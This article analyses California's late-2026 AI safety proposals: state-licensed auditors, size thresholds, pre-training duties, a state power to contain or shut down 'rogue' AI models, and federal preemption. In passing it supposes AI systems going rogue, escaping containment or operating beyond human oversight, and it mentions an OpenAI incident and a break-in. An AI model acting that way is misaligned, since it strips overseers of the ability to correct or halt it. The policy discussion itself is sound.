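The report also suggests stricter rules for auditors than SB 1047, which let developers choose and pay their own. It suggests that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies. At a state Senate hearing in October, Rif Saurous of the evaluation nonprofit METR said auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so they will be invited back. An auditor assigned by the state would have less to lose by reporting bad news, but would still need the company's cooperation to understand the model.

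Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) collects praise for the report from several safety organizations. Its overview draws on two announcements from the governor's office, so it is a poor guide to how widely people agreed. In it, Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI welcomed what he read as a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor, whereas the governor's office described only a power to cap it.

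### Would size still decide who is covered?

The governor's summary includes no compute or cost threshold. Taken literally, its promise of standards for "all AI companies" would cover the startup with a $5 million protein model and finally meet the objection Newsom made in 2024. It would also cover thousands of companies whose products could not plausibly cause a catastrophe.

By contrast, the duty to demonstrate a shutdown is for developers of "large" AI systems, according to CalMatters. A law would have to define "large", and training compute is the obvious measure. The most likely result is basic standards for everyone and heavier duties above a threshold. That would be sensible, but Newsom would then have accepted a size-based trigger for the same duty he declined to impose in 2024.

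The summary also does not specify whether any duty would begin before training. Checks at "all stages" of training would be difficult unless the developer had hired an assessor and agreed on a plan before the run began. Containment would also require preparation before the run, because a developer that verified its shutdown system halfway through would already have done half the training with an unverified system. A bill based on the report could therefore easily bring back duties before training, but legislators would have to write them in. If they required only "ongoing" verification, a developer could reasonably argue that it could wait until some point during the run to begin.

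### Objections to a state shutdown power

AI companies tend to oppose letting a government shut down their models, according to Moses. Anthropic cautiously welcomed the November report, and Cuéllar, now the company's chief global affairs officer, said Anthropic was encouraged by the attention to independent evaluation.

Officials could stop a model by mistake, because they would have to decide within hours about a system they do not run. A shutdown could cut off every user, including hospitals and other essential services. The report partly addresses this risk. Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) says the report describes several layers of intervention rather than a simple on-off switch, so officials might isolate a model or suspend one function before shutting it down completely.

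Accounts differ on when the state could step in. CalMatters says it could do so if a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. A Politico article quoted in Political Wire's *Newsom Proposes AI Rules as ‘Template’ for Washington* (2026) says officials could intervene if they determined that models were "at risk of going rogue". Politico's version would let officials act on a prediction instead of waiting for a failure and a company's refusal, so mistakes would be much more likely.

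A government could also abuse the power, for example by threatening a company whose chatbot gives politically unwelcome answers. Written criteria, an order that expires after a few days and a quick appeal to a judge would reduce this risk. They would also slow the state down a little, which seems acceptable as long as the appeal comes after the shutdown.

A more basic difficulty is that the state may learn of an emergency too late to act. OpenAI stopped the job in its September incident within three hours, but under the proposed rules the state might not have heard about it for two days. Newsweek reports that companies would have to disclose imminent catastrophic risks within 24 hours, which is still too slow for an emergency that develops in a few hours. A state shutdown power would be useful mainly against a company that knows about a problem and keeps going, or in an incident that lasts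 for days. The proposals also include monitors based inside the companies, who could give the state earlier warning.

Like SB 1047's shutdown duty, the power could not reach copies of open weights that other people had downloaded. California also could not enforce orders against a developer in China.

### Where things stood in early December

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in in the week of the report. According to Newsweek, he alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by failing to put proper safeguards and monitoring in place. The case may show how much California can do under existing laws, but it began about four months after the break-in.

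On 1 December, Newsom said he would issue another executive order the following week to help agencies prepare for AI safety laws that the legislature had not yet passed. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026), another CalMatters reprint, reports that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the November recommendations. Newsom did not name them. Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill to control the pace of AI development, and McNerney has proposed one to set safety standards and require evaluations.

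| Measure | Status on 5 December 2026 | New duties for AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Safety framework, release reports, incident reports |
| SB 813 | Signed; criteria for assessors due by May 2027 | None, since assessments are voluntary |
| AB 1405 | Signed; registry due to start in 2029 | None, since the rules apply to auditors |
| Order N-9-26 | In force | None, since it directs state agencies |
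| November report | Recommendations | None unless the legislature acts |
| Becker and McNerney bills | Proposed | None unless they pass |
| Second executive order | Announced, not issued | None expected, since it would direct state agencies |

Newsom will probably not sign any of these bills, because the new legislature meets on 7 December and Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, takes office in January. Becerra called the November report "a starting point that I will build on" and promised to move quickly to put standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and "real shutdown authority" into law. His campaign's *Artificial Intelligence* page had already promised firm rules, written with input from industry, for AI that operates beyond human oversight.

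Newsom wants the legislature to act in a special session. CalMatters reports that this would let the laws take effect immediately, but the state constitution normally delays a special-session law until the 91st day after the session ends. A bill can take effect immediately if it passes as an urgency measure, which requires a two-thirds vote in each house. SB 1047 fell six votes short of a two-thirds vote in the Assembly.

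### Federal attempts to override state law

Congress considered blocking state laws like SB 53 in 2025. Government Technology reported in June that President Trump's spending package included a moratorium on state AI regulation. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, and Newsom signed SB 53 less than three months later.

In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the department has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. Moses lists California's laws among the task force's targets and expects federal resistance to any binding safety requirement.

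A state shutdown power would be easier to challenge in court than SB 53. SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish information, which they can do once for the whole country. An order to stop a model would cut off users in every state, so opponents could argue that California is regulating interstate commerce. A 2023 Supreme Court decision gives California some protection because it upheld the state's pork rules, even though they mostly affected farms elsewhere. But those rules governed what sellers could bring into California. An order limited to copies that serve Californians would be legally safer but much less useful in an emergency, since a model attacking a power grid has to be stopped wherever it runs.

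Newsom has asked Congress and the president to adopt California's framework, or at least to treat it as a minimum that states may exceed. A federal law could instead bar states from requiring more than it does, and would then override both SB 53 and any AI bills Becerra signs.
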